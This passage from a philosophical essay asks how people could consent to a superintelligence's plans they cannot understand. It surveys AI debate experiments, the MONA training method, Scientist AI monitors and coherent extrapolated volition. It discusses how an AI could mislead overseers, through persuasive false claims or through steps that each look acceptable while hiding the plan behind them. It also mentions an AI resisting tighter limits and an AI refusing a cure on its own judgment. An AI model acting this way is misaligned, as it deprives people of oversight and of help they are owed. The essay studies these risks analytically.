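American courts have a remedy for treaties of this kind. In *Jones v. Meehan* (1899), the US Supreme Court considered an 1863 treaty that reserved 640 acres for Moose Dung, a Chippewa chief. His son had leased out part of the land, and a rival leaseholder argued that the family could not lease it without the government's approval. The Court noted that the United States had drafted the treaty in its own language and employed the interpreter. It therefore read the words "in the sense in which they would naturally be understood by the Indians", and ruled that the chief had received full ownership.

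Courts have applied the rule even where the two sides shared very few words. In the 1850s, American officials explained treaties to tribes around Puget Sound in Chinook Jargon, a trading language of about 300 words that had no equivalent for many of the treaties' terms. The treaties gave the tribes a right to fish "in common with" settlers. Washington State argued that this meant only an equal chance to catch fish. In 1979 the Supreme Court ruled that the tribes were entitled to a share of the fish, because they had understood that they could go on living by fishing.

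In both cases the weaker side had some understanding that a court could enforce. If a superintelligence's plan contained a clause with no counterpart in human concepts, people would have no understanding of it for a court to enforce. The court could instead apply a stricter version of the rule, under which people keep whatever they did not knowingly give up, so the clause would give the designer no rights.

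This version fits Millum and Bromwich's view of consent but, as with the anteater farms, the plan might not work without the part nobody had agreed to. A court would also have to recognise when the designer had exceeded its permission. That would be harder than seeing that a governor has jailed a chief, because a judge might be unable to tell which of a million small changes to prices and timetables relied on the clause she did not understand.

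The remedy also needs someone who can make the stronger side comply. The Supreme Court could enforce its reading because American officials accepted its authority. The Waitangi Tribunal published its finding 174 years after the signing, and New Zealand's government did not give up sovereignty as a result. A superintelligence would be bound by such a rule only if it accepted the authority of human courts or people could force it to obey them.

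### Agreement after a conversation with an AI

The simplest way to catch a misunderstanding before anyone signs is to explain the plan and see whether people agree, but this works badly if the designer is very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In the first experiment, participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted about it with an AI or a human for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Elite debaters, four of them former world champions, moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about an unrelated topic did. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research.

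The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers held it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters given extra coaching. The claims did not have to be accurate. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with the listener's sense that her partner had made things up. People felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

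Agreement is evidence of understanding only if people who understand a plan are more likely to agree to it than people who don't. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of the people who hear about a plan understand it. If 60 percent of those who understand it agree to it, and 20 percent of those who don't, then 75 percent of supporters understand the plan. Now suppose a persuasive AI raises those rates to 70 and 60 percent. Total support rises from 40 to 65 percent, but only 54 percent of supporters understand the plan, compared with 50 percent of everyone who heard about it, so agreement is now very weak evidence of understanding.

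Hackenburg and colleagues' participants already had the concepts they needed to discuss the policies, so it is uncertain how people would respond to a plan they could not understand. They might be unable to argue back, or they might refuse. The first possibility has slight support, because the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

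Waiting would help. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed many of the same people five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. A legislature could ask people to confirm their agreement after several months of not discussing the plan with the AI, though this would be hard to arrange if they used the AI every day. People who still agreed might not understand the plan.

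### Asking people to explain the plan back

Asking a patient to describe an operation in her own words reveals more about her understanding than asking whether she feels informed.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more demanding check for people who decide whether to deploy advanced AI. The decision-maker would have to show that she can reason with the case for the system's safety, explain it, predict what follows from it, challenge it, and revise it when something changes. She would also list what she does not understand and say whether it matters. Barrett and colleagues devised such tests for a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI to write code. Nobody has taken the tests yet, so how well they would work is unknown.

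A person could probably pass most of these tests and still be misled. A villager who had listened carefully to the quarry company could explain the road, reason about it and correctly predict her new driving time. That would show she had absorbed the explanation, but the explanation could still be false or incomplete. Asking her to challenge it is more useful, because she might think of an objection that the spokeswoman had avoided.

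Predictions become a better test once the plan is running, because before then only the designer may be able to tell people whether their predictions are right. If people who passed every test keep being surprised by what happens, something is wrong with the explanation they received. Even correct predictions would not prove understanding, as the chess lessons from AlphaZero illustrated.

### Advice from someone on the weaker side

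English law sometimes calls for a third person to explain a deal. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge* (2001), the House of Lords considered wives who had offered their homes as security for their husbands' business debts. It said the bank should make sure that a solicitor explains the risks to the wife in plain language, without her husband present, and makes clear that she has a choice. The bank should also give the solicitor the financial details he needs, because otherwise he could advise her only on what the couple told him.

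Independent advice is evidence that someone who knows more than the weaker party, and has a duty to her, has looked at the deal and explained its risks. The missionaries were advisers of a sort to the chiefs at Waitangi. But Williams was not independent, because he had translated the treaty for Hobson and wanted the chiefs to sign it.

People can sometimes tell that advice has failed. They may learn that the adviser has a stake in the answer, or that two advisers who have never spoken to each other give incompatible accounts of the same clause. They may also find that an adviser cannot answer an ordinary question without going back to the designer. This last failure could be very common with a superintelligence's plan, because a human lawyer would often be passing on what the AI had told her.

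Another AI might understand more of the plan, but people would then need a reason to trust that AI. If the same company had trained both systems on the same data, they might make the same mistakes. A more capable adviser can also make people's judgments worse. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which judges agreed more often with a single AI adviser when it was a stronger model, and became less accurate as a result. These advisers had to defend an assigned answer, whether or not it was right. The result matters here because people may not know whether an AI is arguing for an assigned answer or trying to give them the right one.

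### Rival AIs before a human judge

Another approach is to give a second AI a reason to contradict the first. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge who knows less than either. They hoped that telling a convincing lie would be harder than exposing one. The judge would only need to recognise a flaw in a plan when the rival AI pointed it out, rather than find it alone.

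"AI safety via debate" supports its proposal with a result from the theory of computation. A judge with limited time who hears from one adviser can settle problems in a class called NP, whose correct answers have short proofs. A judge who hears two advisers debate can settle problems in PSPACE, which most researchers believe is much larger. The full argument for an answer may have too many branches for the judge to read, but the debaters follow only the branch they disagree about, until they reach a step small enough for her to check. The result assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that she judges this last step correctly.

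In many of the early experiments, the debaters had read a story that the judge could not see. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023) found that judges answered 84 percent of questions correctly after a debate and 74 percent after hearing from a single expert. In a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues, human judges scored 88 percent after debates between AI systems and 60 percent without help. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) notes that when no information was hidden from the judge, debate gave no consistent advantage over letting judges answer directly. A hidden story is also a poor stand-in for a superintelligence's knowledge, because the judge could have understood the story if allowed to read it.

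More recent studies have used questions on which people already hold mistaken beliefs. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, half of them sceptical of mainstream views about COVID-19. The participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, before and after questioning either two AI debaters or one AI adviser. The adviser defended an assigned answer that was right about half the time. Carro and colleagues asked 507 people to choose between a true and a false statement about a little-known development in science or technology. Each person took part in only one of five versions of the experiment. The AI debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

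| Study | Correct before and after a debate | Correct before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, individual judges | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues, group votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% → 65.3% | Not tested |

Debate helped in both studies, but a single adviser did not. A single adviser could also do more damage than the averages suggest. When the adviser in Rahman and colleagues' study argued for a wrong answer, judges who had started with the right one kept it only 49.3 percent of the time, even though they could ask questions.

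The gains from debate are encouraging but modest. Individual judges in Carro and colleagues' study went from worse than chance to slightly better. Of those who were very confident after the debate, 75 percent were right, but only about a quarter of all judges were that confident. Such results would help in deciding which verdicts to review, but they would be a weak basis for accepting an arrangement that nobody could later leave.

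Judges can also be swayed by how a case is presented. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that a change in how one side presented its case moved the verdicts of 369 people 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was right.

People could have a weaker AI that they trust do the judging, but the evidence on this is mixed. Rahman and colleagues found that AI judges with human-like personas were right 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent for people. In Carro and colleagues' study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. A wider gap in ability may make oversight less reliable. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate did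 best, though every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

A verdict shows that the judge thought one answer held up better against a rival as capable as its defender, but the judge may not understand the plan. Debate could still be useful for consent, because the rivals can argue about consequences in the judge's own terms. A rival could warn the ants that more of them would die under the deal without explaining what a farm is. But it would need a reason to warn them, and two copies of one model might share interests or blind spots.

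People could test the judges by slipping in questions with known answers. Judges who did badly on those would deserve little trust in their other verdicts. Even judges who did well might still fail on the harder questions that would matter most with a superintelligence.

### Proofs that a computer can check

A computer can check a mathematical proof without being swayed by eloquence, as a human judge of a debate may be. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author writes an exact statement and then a proof of it. A small program called the kernel checks every step against basic rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step fails. This works even if the author is much cleverer than the people running the check.

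OpenAI provided a large example on 6 October 2026, when it released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised fourteen others. An independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted did not endorse the results, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

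The latest account, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (29 November 2026), reports that about 42 percent of the main results have a Lean proof. OpenAI has acknowledged that some of the others may contain errors. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but expects some of the proofs without Lean checks to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

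People who rely on a proof may not understand it, even if it has passed the check. Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a *Financial Times* article, quotes a number theorist in London whose research was affected by one of OpenAI's proofs. He was glad the problem was solved but did not know whether anyone understood the proof. A more extreme case followed on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced that he had used the company's AI to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean and is too long for any person to check. The non-profit organisation that develops Lean ran the checker on it and declared "full confidence" in the result.

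People sometimes come to understand an AI's result only after it has been produced. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an eighty-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points on a plane. On the day of the announcement, nine mathematicians published a companion paper that verified the argument and put it into terms other mathematicians could use (Park, *Automation Without Understanding*, 2026). But this takes experts' time, and hundreds of results arrived together in October. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one of those had a Lean proof (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026).

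A valid proof may also prove the wrong thing. Four days after the release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) pointed out that nobody had yet confirmed that the statements in Lean matched the original problems. Such mismatches do happen. Park reports that when one team had an automated system translate the Erdős result into Lean, the system filled gaps in Lean's library with placeholders that the checker accepted but that proved nothing. Another team completed the translation by assuming two deep theorems without proof.

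For a famous problem, checking the statement is the easier part. Mathematicians have known exactly what the Riemann hypothesis is for more than a century, so they can check that a short formal statement matches it and leave the 17 million lines to the computer. There is no such agreement about what makes an arrangement good for people. Suppose an AI proves that its new rules won't make anyone on an organ waiting list wait longer. The proof could be valid even if the rules achieve this by removing the sickest patients from the list. A proof about an arrangement also rests on assumptions about how people behave, which logic alone cannot confirm.

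The kernel rejects an invalid proof immediately, but it doesn't check whether the statement being proved was well chosen. People could reduce this risk by writing the statement themselves before the AI offers a proof, and by testing it on cases they already understand. Someone who tested the organ rules on a list that had suddenly become shorter would see the problem. But she would first have to think of that test, which is harder when nobody has seen that kind of flaw before.

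### A record of success

If people cannot check the plan, they can look at how the designer's earlier plans turned out. *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) observes that people trust a chess engine's move because the engine wins, not because they understand the move. A good record is evidence that the designer succeeds at tasks like those it has already done. But a record reveals a failure only after it has happened. That may be tolerable for a thousand small plans that people can reverse, but not for a single plan that covers everyone.

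People also have to be able to tell a success from a failure. This is easy in chess, where nobody disputes who won. But ants that judged the humans by the number of dead anteaters would have rated them highly even if the arrangement had harmed the ants in other ways.

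## Protecting a party that cannot understand: limits on the designer and decisions on its behalf

People who could not understand a superintelligence's plans could limit it to arrangements they can follow, or let it do what it thinks they would want if they understood. A woman going abroad for a year faces a similar choice when she instructs the neighbour looking after her house. If she tells him to water the plants and touch nothing else, he will have to leave a burst pipe alone. If she tells him to do whatever she would want, he will mend the pipe, but he may also replace her kitchen.

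Conitzer applies both approaches to the ants. In five of his memoirs the humans work under a limit, and in a sixth they try to determine what the ants would want. In the remaining memoir, the one with the anteater farms, the humans have no limit and consider only the ants' wish for dead anteaters.

### Limits on what the helpers may do

In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants, spear anteaters and do nothing else. They never develop a theory of disease. When the ants start dying in large numbers, the humans don't know what to do, or even whether to respond. They carry on helping the survivors and are "not especially troubled", because they are still doing their tasks well. Humans like these would never think of breeding anteaters, but they also give the ants no protection against disease.

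The humans in the third memoir may study whatever they like in their free time, but their work for the ants stays the same. They quickly identify the fungus that is killing the ants but do nothing about it. By then so many colonies have collapsed that the humans have fewer bridges to build and even more time to study. Conitzer suggests that the humans could fail to act if they had learned their job by copying demonstrations, or if they had a rule against acting on theories that the ants cannot understand. Such a rule might sound reasonable in a hospital that uses AI, but here it would stop the humans from using what they know about the fungus to help the ants.

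The fourth memoir, in which the humans may inform the ants but not act for them, fails partly because the humans cannot explain disease to an ant. Even information the ants understand doesn't always save them, since some learn where a predator is but cannot get away, and the humans are not allowed to step in. Conitzer compares this arrangement with "Scientist AI", a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their system would form theories to explain what it observes and answer questions with stated degrees of confidence, but it would have no goals of its own in the world. The paper also suggests using it as a guard that estimates how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

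People would get more out of such a system than the ants do, because someone who has never heard of bacteria can follow advice to boil her water. An AI that only answers questions could still influence people through its choice of what to mention, as the quarry company did with its road. Conitzer also wonders whether the AI would try to acquire more computing power to improve its answers, and whether people would eventually give in and let it act, but he assumes for the sake of argument that neither happens.

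In the fifth memoir, the humans may act on what they have learned, but only in ways the ants can recognise. They can turn an infected ant away from its colony and keep other ants away from it. They may not make an antifungal, because that is too far beyond anything an ant could understand. Without one, many colonies collapse. Conitzer points out a possible loophole, in which humans who enjoyed killing anteaters could steer ants towards one and then spear it at the last moment. The ants would recognise both actions but not the plan behind them.

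*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method that might close this loophole. After each step, the AI gets credit for how good that step looks to an overseer, but not for what the step makes possible later. A human trained this way who steered an ant towards an anteater would earn nothing extra when the anteater ate it, so the scheme would not be worth learning. The drawback is that the AI also has little reason to learn a good plan whose early steps make no sense to the overseer.

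The sixth memoir reverses the rule, so the humans may do anything except alter what the ants hold sacred, above all the Ant Hill. They fill Mars with laboratories, guard against new diseases, begin to deal with meteorites and volcanoes, and plan to move the Earth as the sun ages. The ants stay where they are and do not know what a planet is. Conitzer thinks some people might accept this, but he is uneasy about putting a whole universe to work for one species on one planet. He also suspects that the ants might have liked to live on other planets, even if their hills there were slightly different.

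It may be impossible to separate what is sacred from everything else. The ants could not settle whether a ventilation shaft that kept the fungus out would count as a change to the hill. A sacred concept may also not refer to anything real. In an example Conitzer borrows, people care about what happens to ghosts, and an AI that realises there are no ghosts has no obvious way to respect that concern.

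*Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014), a guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), describes several ways to give an AI acceptable motives, two of which resemble these limits. Direct specification means writing the right motives into the AI, as in Isaac Asimov's stories about robots that must obey fixed laws. Domestication means giving the AI modest aims, so it never tries to do much.

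| Memoir | What the humans may do | Harm the rule prevents | Benefit it forgoes | Similar AI proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Familiar tasks only | Inventions such as the anteater farm | Any knowledge of the disease, and so any cure | Domestication |
| 3 | Study anything, but help only as before | Schemes based on theories the ants cannot follow | A cure, although the humans know the cause | Training an AI on demonstrations |
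| 4 | Inform the ants, but not act | All direct interference | A cure, and rescue from predators | Scientist AI |
| 5 | Take actions that the ants recognise | Farms and other unfamiliar projects | The antifungal | MONA |
| 6 | Anything that leaves sacred things unchanged | Damage to the hill and the life in it | Better hills, and life on other planets | Fixed laws like Asimov's |

Conitzer himself makes the comparisons for the third and fourth memoirs, and the others are inferences from his descriptions. Only the sixth rule leaves the humans free to fight the fungus, because it lets them do almost anything outside the hill, where the ants would have no idea what was going on.

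### The Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences

The humans in the seventh memoir have given up asking the ants about anything complicated. A council decides what the ants would want "if only they could comprehend what we comprehend", based on how ants behave and the little communication that is possible. The narrator, a junior engineer, helps send some ants on a spaceship at close to the speed of light. Time will pass more slowly on the ship, so these ants will see other colonies develop quickly.

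The Council was divided about this. Its members have more rival theories of how to interpret ants than the engineer has had time to read. He considers the Council the best method anyone has thought of. It has now moved on to what ants would want in situations involving quantum physics.

Conitzer compares this with AI that starts out uncertain about what people want and learns from what they do. Observation works well when the choice resembles earlier ones. A colony that always takes sugar over salt, for example, will probably want sugar tomorrow. But theories that all correctly predict the sugar choice could imply different things about the spaceship, and observing ordinary ants would not show which theory was right.

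### Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known plan of this kind for humans comes from Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. It is in box B. Someone who knew this and handed over box A would be doing what Fred said without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B, and he proposes that a superintelligence should work out the volition of humanity as a whole. In outline, it would do the following:

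1. Correct people's factual mistakes, as with the diamond.
2. Work out what people would decide if they thought for longer or more clearly. Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a simpler way after another week.
3. Take into account the kind of people they wish they were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to stop hating people one day. The AI would leave the murder out of Fred's volition.
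4. Imagine people developing in each other's company, since they learn from one another and argue about morality together.
5. Act where the resulting wishes agree, and leave options open where they don't. Yudkowsky does not mean a majority vote. A strong, settled wish held by 10 percent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 percent.
6. Apply the procedure to itself. If people would not want an AI to treat them in this way, it should replace the procedure with something they would want, or shut down.

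Yudkowsky knew that this could lead far from what people say they want, and he proposed measuring the distance. A person would readily agree to a short-distance result once somebody explained it, would need a long education before agreeing to a medium-distance one, and would find a long-distance one "blankly incomprehensible", even though it was supposedly her own wish. He used "spread" for how unpredictable the result is and "muddle" for how much a person's wishes contradict each other. If there was too much of either, the AI should stop or call a programmer instead of guessing.

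Yudkowsky wanted the AI to be slower to act on a "yes" from people's far more advanced selves than on a "no". Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that those selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could grasp. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop them destroying the cheesecakes they have.

This caution fits the ants' situation. The Council could be fairly confident that an ant, with the values it already has, would object to the farms if it knew humans were releasing anteaters beside its colony. Whether an ant would agree to the spaceship depends on what it would enjoy if it understood relativity, and the Council can only speculate about that.

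Later in the same essay, however, Yudkowsky moved this rule out of the starting procedure. He worried that it might make large improvements to the procedure too hard, and came to see it instead as a feature of a world people might like to live in. In that world, he imagined, the AI would set a few background rules that people could learn and understand in a reasonable time, and would not manage every detail of their lives. He therefore expected people might choose an understandable limit on the designer if the AI correctly worked out what they wanted.

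Yudkowsky was much stricter about what humans may do to each other. A friend should not go beyond what Fred would readily agree to, because people are bad at working out what others really want and too fond of interfering. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept his decision. Yudkowsky does not hold a superintelligence to this rule, since it would not share those particular weaknesses. But Fred could not confirm that, because an AI that had misjudged him would also tell him that he really wanted the plan.

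### Bostrom's indirect normativity

Bostrom calls the general approach indirect normativity and treats coherent extrapolated volition as one example. He argues that people are probably wrong about some important moral questions, as earlier generations were about slavery. If people wrote their present values into a superintelligence, they might make those mistakes permanent. A superintelligence is more likely than people to be right about most subjects, so he thinks they should leave as much of the thinking to it as they can. They would specify only a method or a standard, such as "what we would want if we knew more", and the AI would work out what that requires and act on it.

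Bostrom likes that this leaves room for moral growth. *Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's summary of his chapter on the subject, quotes his hope that under better conditions people's moral beliefs might lose "their current defects and limitations". But people can approve of a method without foreseeing its results, as with the widow's choice of a trustee.

### Whether imaginary agreement can justify anything

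Both proposals rely on hypothetical consent, which many philosophers distrust. John Rawls used it when he asked which principles of justice people would choose if they temporarily forgot their own talents, tastes and ambitions. In *The Original Position* (1973), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that nobody had in fact chosen those principles, and that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all".

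Dworkin illustrates this with a poker game in which the players discover, in the middle of a hand, that the deck is one card short. One player wants to deal again, and another refuses because he is about to win. The player who refuses would have accepted a rule requiring a new deal if someone had proposed it before the game. Dworkin thinks this shows, at most, that the rule is fair. In his view, its fairness is the real reason to follow it, and the imaginary agreement adds nothing to that reason.

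Hypothetical consent can even support an injustice. Suppose a man doesn't know on Monday that his painting is valuable and would gladly take $100 for it. On Tuesday he learns what it is worth. It would be absurd for a court to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday because he would have agreed on Monday. A designer that could choose the conditions under which people "would have agreed" could justify many plans this way.

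Dworkin makes an exception for a doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding. If the man would have accepted a transfusion, that matters because his will was already inclined towards it and he loses nothing by not being asked. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch (2017) starts from similar cases and tries to explain why the patient's imagined agreement matters.

Enoch first answers an objection much like the one about the poker game. If the transfusion is permissible because the patient would consent, and she would consent because she wants to live, then her wish to live seems to justify the transfusion directly, and her hypothetical consent adds nothing. He replies that patients might consent for many reasons, such as fear of death, duty to their families or a philosophy paper they want to finish. The doctor needs to know only that she would consent, not why.

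Enoch then compares two unconscious patients who would both refuse a blood transfusion if they were awake. One is a Christian Scientist who objects on religious grounds, and the other is afraid of needles but wishes he were not. Enoch thinks a doctor may give the second patient blood but should hesitate to give it to the first, because her refusal comes from a commitment central to her life. The second patient sees his fear as something to overcome, and it does not prevent treatment while he is unconscious.

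He concludes that actual consent protects both non-alienation, which means living in line with one's own deep commitments, and sovereignty, which means having the final say. If a daughter won't pass her father the salt because she worries about his health, she does not alienate him from anything important, but she does override his decision about his own dinner. Hypothetical consent can sometimes protect a person from alienation, but it cannot give them the final say, because they have not actually made the decision.

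Enoch therefore thinks that hypothetical consent cannot justify political authority. A dictatorship that governed in line with everybody's deepest commitments would still be a dictatorship. The same seems true of an AI that governed people by their extrapolated volition, however accurately it had worked out what that was. The AI's plans might suit people very well, which would count in favour of the plans, but the people would not be making the decisions.

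### An ant that could judge space travel

Waking the unconscious patient would not change what she cares about, but an ant would need language, a knowledge of physics and a sense of the future to have an opinion on near-light-speed travel. Conitzer doubts that it is even meaningful to ask what the ants would want, because they would have to be different from what they are. Any answer would come from a different kind of creature, and there is no obvious reason why it should apply to an ordinary ant.

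Courts have had to make decisions for patients who could not understand them. In *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz* (1977), the highest court of Massachusetts considered Joseph Saikewicz, a 67-year-old man with leukaemia who had been profoundly intellectually disabled all his life. Most people with his disease chose chemotherapy. The court asked what he would choose if he were competent, but took into account that he would go through the treatment without understanding why anyone was hurting him. On that basis, it agreed that doctors could withhold the treatment.

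Four years later, in *In re Storar*, New York's highest court refused to ask the question. John Storar was 52, had cancer, and had a mental age of about eighteen months. His mother wanted his blood transfusions to stop. The court quoted an expert witness, who compared asking what Storar would want if he were competent to asking "if it snowed all summer would it then be winter?" The court treated him as it would a small child and held that the transfusions should have continued.

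The Massachusetts approach answers part of the objection. Enoch mentions the similar idea of asking what a person's ideal adviser would recommend for her as she actually is. The clever ant would then advise on behalf of the ordinary one and would not order a physics library for it. But its advice would still depend on how somebody had made it clever. One enhanced ant might have become curious about the stars, while another still cared only for the colony, and nothing about the original ant determines which is its proper adviser.

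The more people would have to change to understand a plan, the more the objection applies to them. A woman who spends ten years studying economics is still herself, and her younger self has good reason to listen to her. But if she would need a different kind of mind to judge the plan, her supposed approval would be little better than the ant's.

### How proxies decide for patients

People who decide for incapacitated patients generally use one of two standards. Under substituted judgment, the proxy tries to choose what the patient would have chosen, based on what the patient said and how they lived. A daughter uses this standard when she stops her father's treatment because he always said he would hate to live on machines. Under the best-interests standard, the proxy chooses what would be best for the patient. A judge who orders an operation for a baby has to use this standard, because the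 baby has never formed any views about surgery.

Human proxies are not especially good at substituted judgment. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies in which patients and their proxies separately answered questions about treatment in imagined situations. The proxies gave the patient's answer 68 percent of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them or had already discussed treatment with them. A superintelligence that knew someone well could probably be more accurate. But the researchers could score the proxies only because the patients could answer for themselves. If people could not understand a plan, they could not give the answers needed to check an AI's claim about what they would want from it.

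The Council starts with substituted judgment but may end up applying a best-interests standard. Conitzer imagines it deciding simply to give the ants as much pleasure and as little pain as possible. He thinks this would reflect the Council's view of what is good for ants more than anything the ants want, so it would not be alignment in the usual sense.

A proxy would have much more evidence of what people want than of what ants want. People have said a great deal about freedom, family, fairness and suffering, and an AI could use this to judge many unfamiliar plans. English law might be a useful model for cases where these views give only partial guidance. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires proxies to act in a person's best interests, but also to consider the person's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values. Under a similar rule, an AI would stay close to the views people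 have expressed where those settle the question, and would otherwise have to rely on its own idea of what is good for them.

### Why it matters whether there are moral facts

Moral realism is the view that some things are right or wrong as a matter of fact, whatever anyone thinks. If it is true, the Council could stop guessing about an impossible ant and try to find out how humans ought to treat real ones. Conitzer hopes a superintelligence would be better than people at discovering what is right, but it would also have to be inclined to do what is right. He thinks it might be, either by nature or because people had pushed it far enough in that direction for it to work out the rest. If there are no moral facts, nothing corrects a slightly wrong instruction, and outcomes like the farms are harder to avoid.

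Bostrom considers telling a superintelligence to do what is morally right. If it concludes that there are no moral facts, it could fall back on coherent extrapolated volition or shut itself down. But he notes that morality might be very demanding. If the right thing were to create as much pleasure as possible, the AI might turn everything, including people, into whatever material produced pleasure most efficiently. He therefore suggests the milder instruction to choose the morally permissible action that people's extrapolated volition would prefer.

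Moral realism would not make consent unnecessary. One of the moral facts might be that adults have a right to decide how they live, and a superintelligence that discovered this would know that it had to ask. It could also know what is right and not do it. And people deciding whether to trust the AI would first have to know whether moral realism is true, which philosophers have long disputed.

### A "philosophy-complete" problem

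Conitzer suggests that aligning a superintelligence may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that to do it really well, people might have to be able to resolve every sensible question in philosophy. He adapts the term from computer science, where a problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and a solution to it would also provide a solution to every other problem in the class.

His examples support a weaker version of this. The Council needs to know whether morality is factual and whether anyone can learn from the outside what it is like to be an ant, but it is less clear why it would need to settle whether a statue is a different object from the clay it is made of. Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* adds the question of what to do about human values shaped by natural selection, which some philosophers argue we have reason to distrust. For example, parents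 care far more about their own children than about strangers' children, and an AI extrapolating their wishes would have to decide whether to keep this preference or treat it as an accident of evolution.

A problem can be complete and still have useful approximate answers. Computer scientists do not expect to find a fast method that always solves an NP-complete problem perfectly, but companies can still find workable answers to such problems when they plan delivery routes. Conitzer hopes that people might likewise find reasonably good answers about alignment, with help from AI that is advanced but not superhuman, or through a long period of reflection if nobody is racing to build a superintelligence. An AI that did much of the philosophy would have to do it in a way people could accept. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, treats this as a part of alignment that deserves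 separate attention.

The limits in the earlier memoirs require much less philosophy. Nobody has to know whether moral realism is true, or what an ant would think of relativity, to forbid humans from doing anything an ant wouldn't recognise.

### Settling for less help

Conitzer acknowledges that some of his limited helpers may be "not that bad". The ants would miss many opportunities, "but maybe we can settle for that", provided that people who choose such a limit admit what is lost. This may be the best reply to his chapter, because the fungus would have destroyed the colonies even if there had been no humans. Helpers who can't stop it leave the ants no worse off in that respect, and the ants still get bridges and fewer anteaters in the meantime.

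Whether the limit is worth accepting depends on how bad the alternative could be. In an invented example, limited helpers leave the ants 7 units better off, while unlimited helpers leave them 100 better off if the helpers behave well and 53 worse off if the helpers build farms. If p is the probability of farms, unlimited help leaves the ants 100(1 − p) − 53p units better off on average, which is more than 7 as long as p is below about 61 percent. On these figures, the ants should take a considerable risk to get the cure. But if the bad outcome is the end of all ants, counted as 10,000 units worse, they should accept the limit unless p is below about 0.9 percent.

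The same reasoning counts against the limit if the fungus could wipe out every colony, because it would make little difference to the ants whether they died from too much help or too little. An advocate of limits could reply that building something that kills people is worse than leaving a disease uncured, but this is unlikely to console people who have the disease.

Humans would probably give up less than the ants do, because they can recognise far more, including medicines such as the antifungal that an ant cannot understand. A human version of the fifth memoir's rule could therefore permit new drugs, crops and machines whose workings people did not understand, as long as people understood and could check their effects. This would be less strict than Conitzer's rule but also less safe, since a drug might have an effect that nobody thought to test for. It would mostly rule out plans whose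 effects people could not describe, so they might miss something wonderful without ever knowing what it was.

People could also relax a limit as they learned more. If an AI that only answered questions had taught doctors enough to judge a new kind of treatment, a government could permit that treatment and still forbid others. Tightening a limit on an AI already free to act would be harder, especially if it believed people would want it to stay free.

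The harm would fall unevenly. Most people, being healthy, might be content with a rule that kept a dying woman from the only cure. But she could understand the rule, see how it harmed her and argue for an exception, and other people could follow her argument. If an AI refused her the cure because of what humanity would want after ten thousand years of reflection, she would not know how to reply.

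## Judging rule that the governed cannot follow

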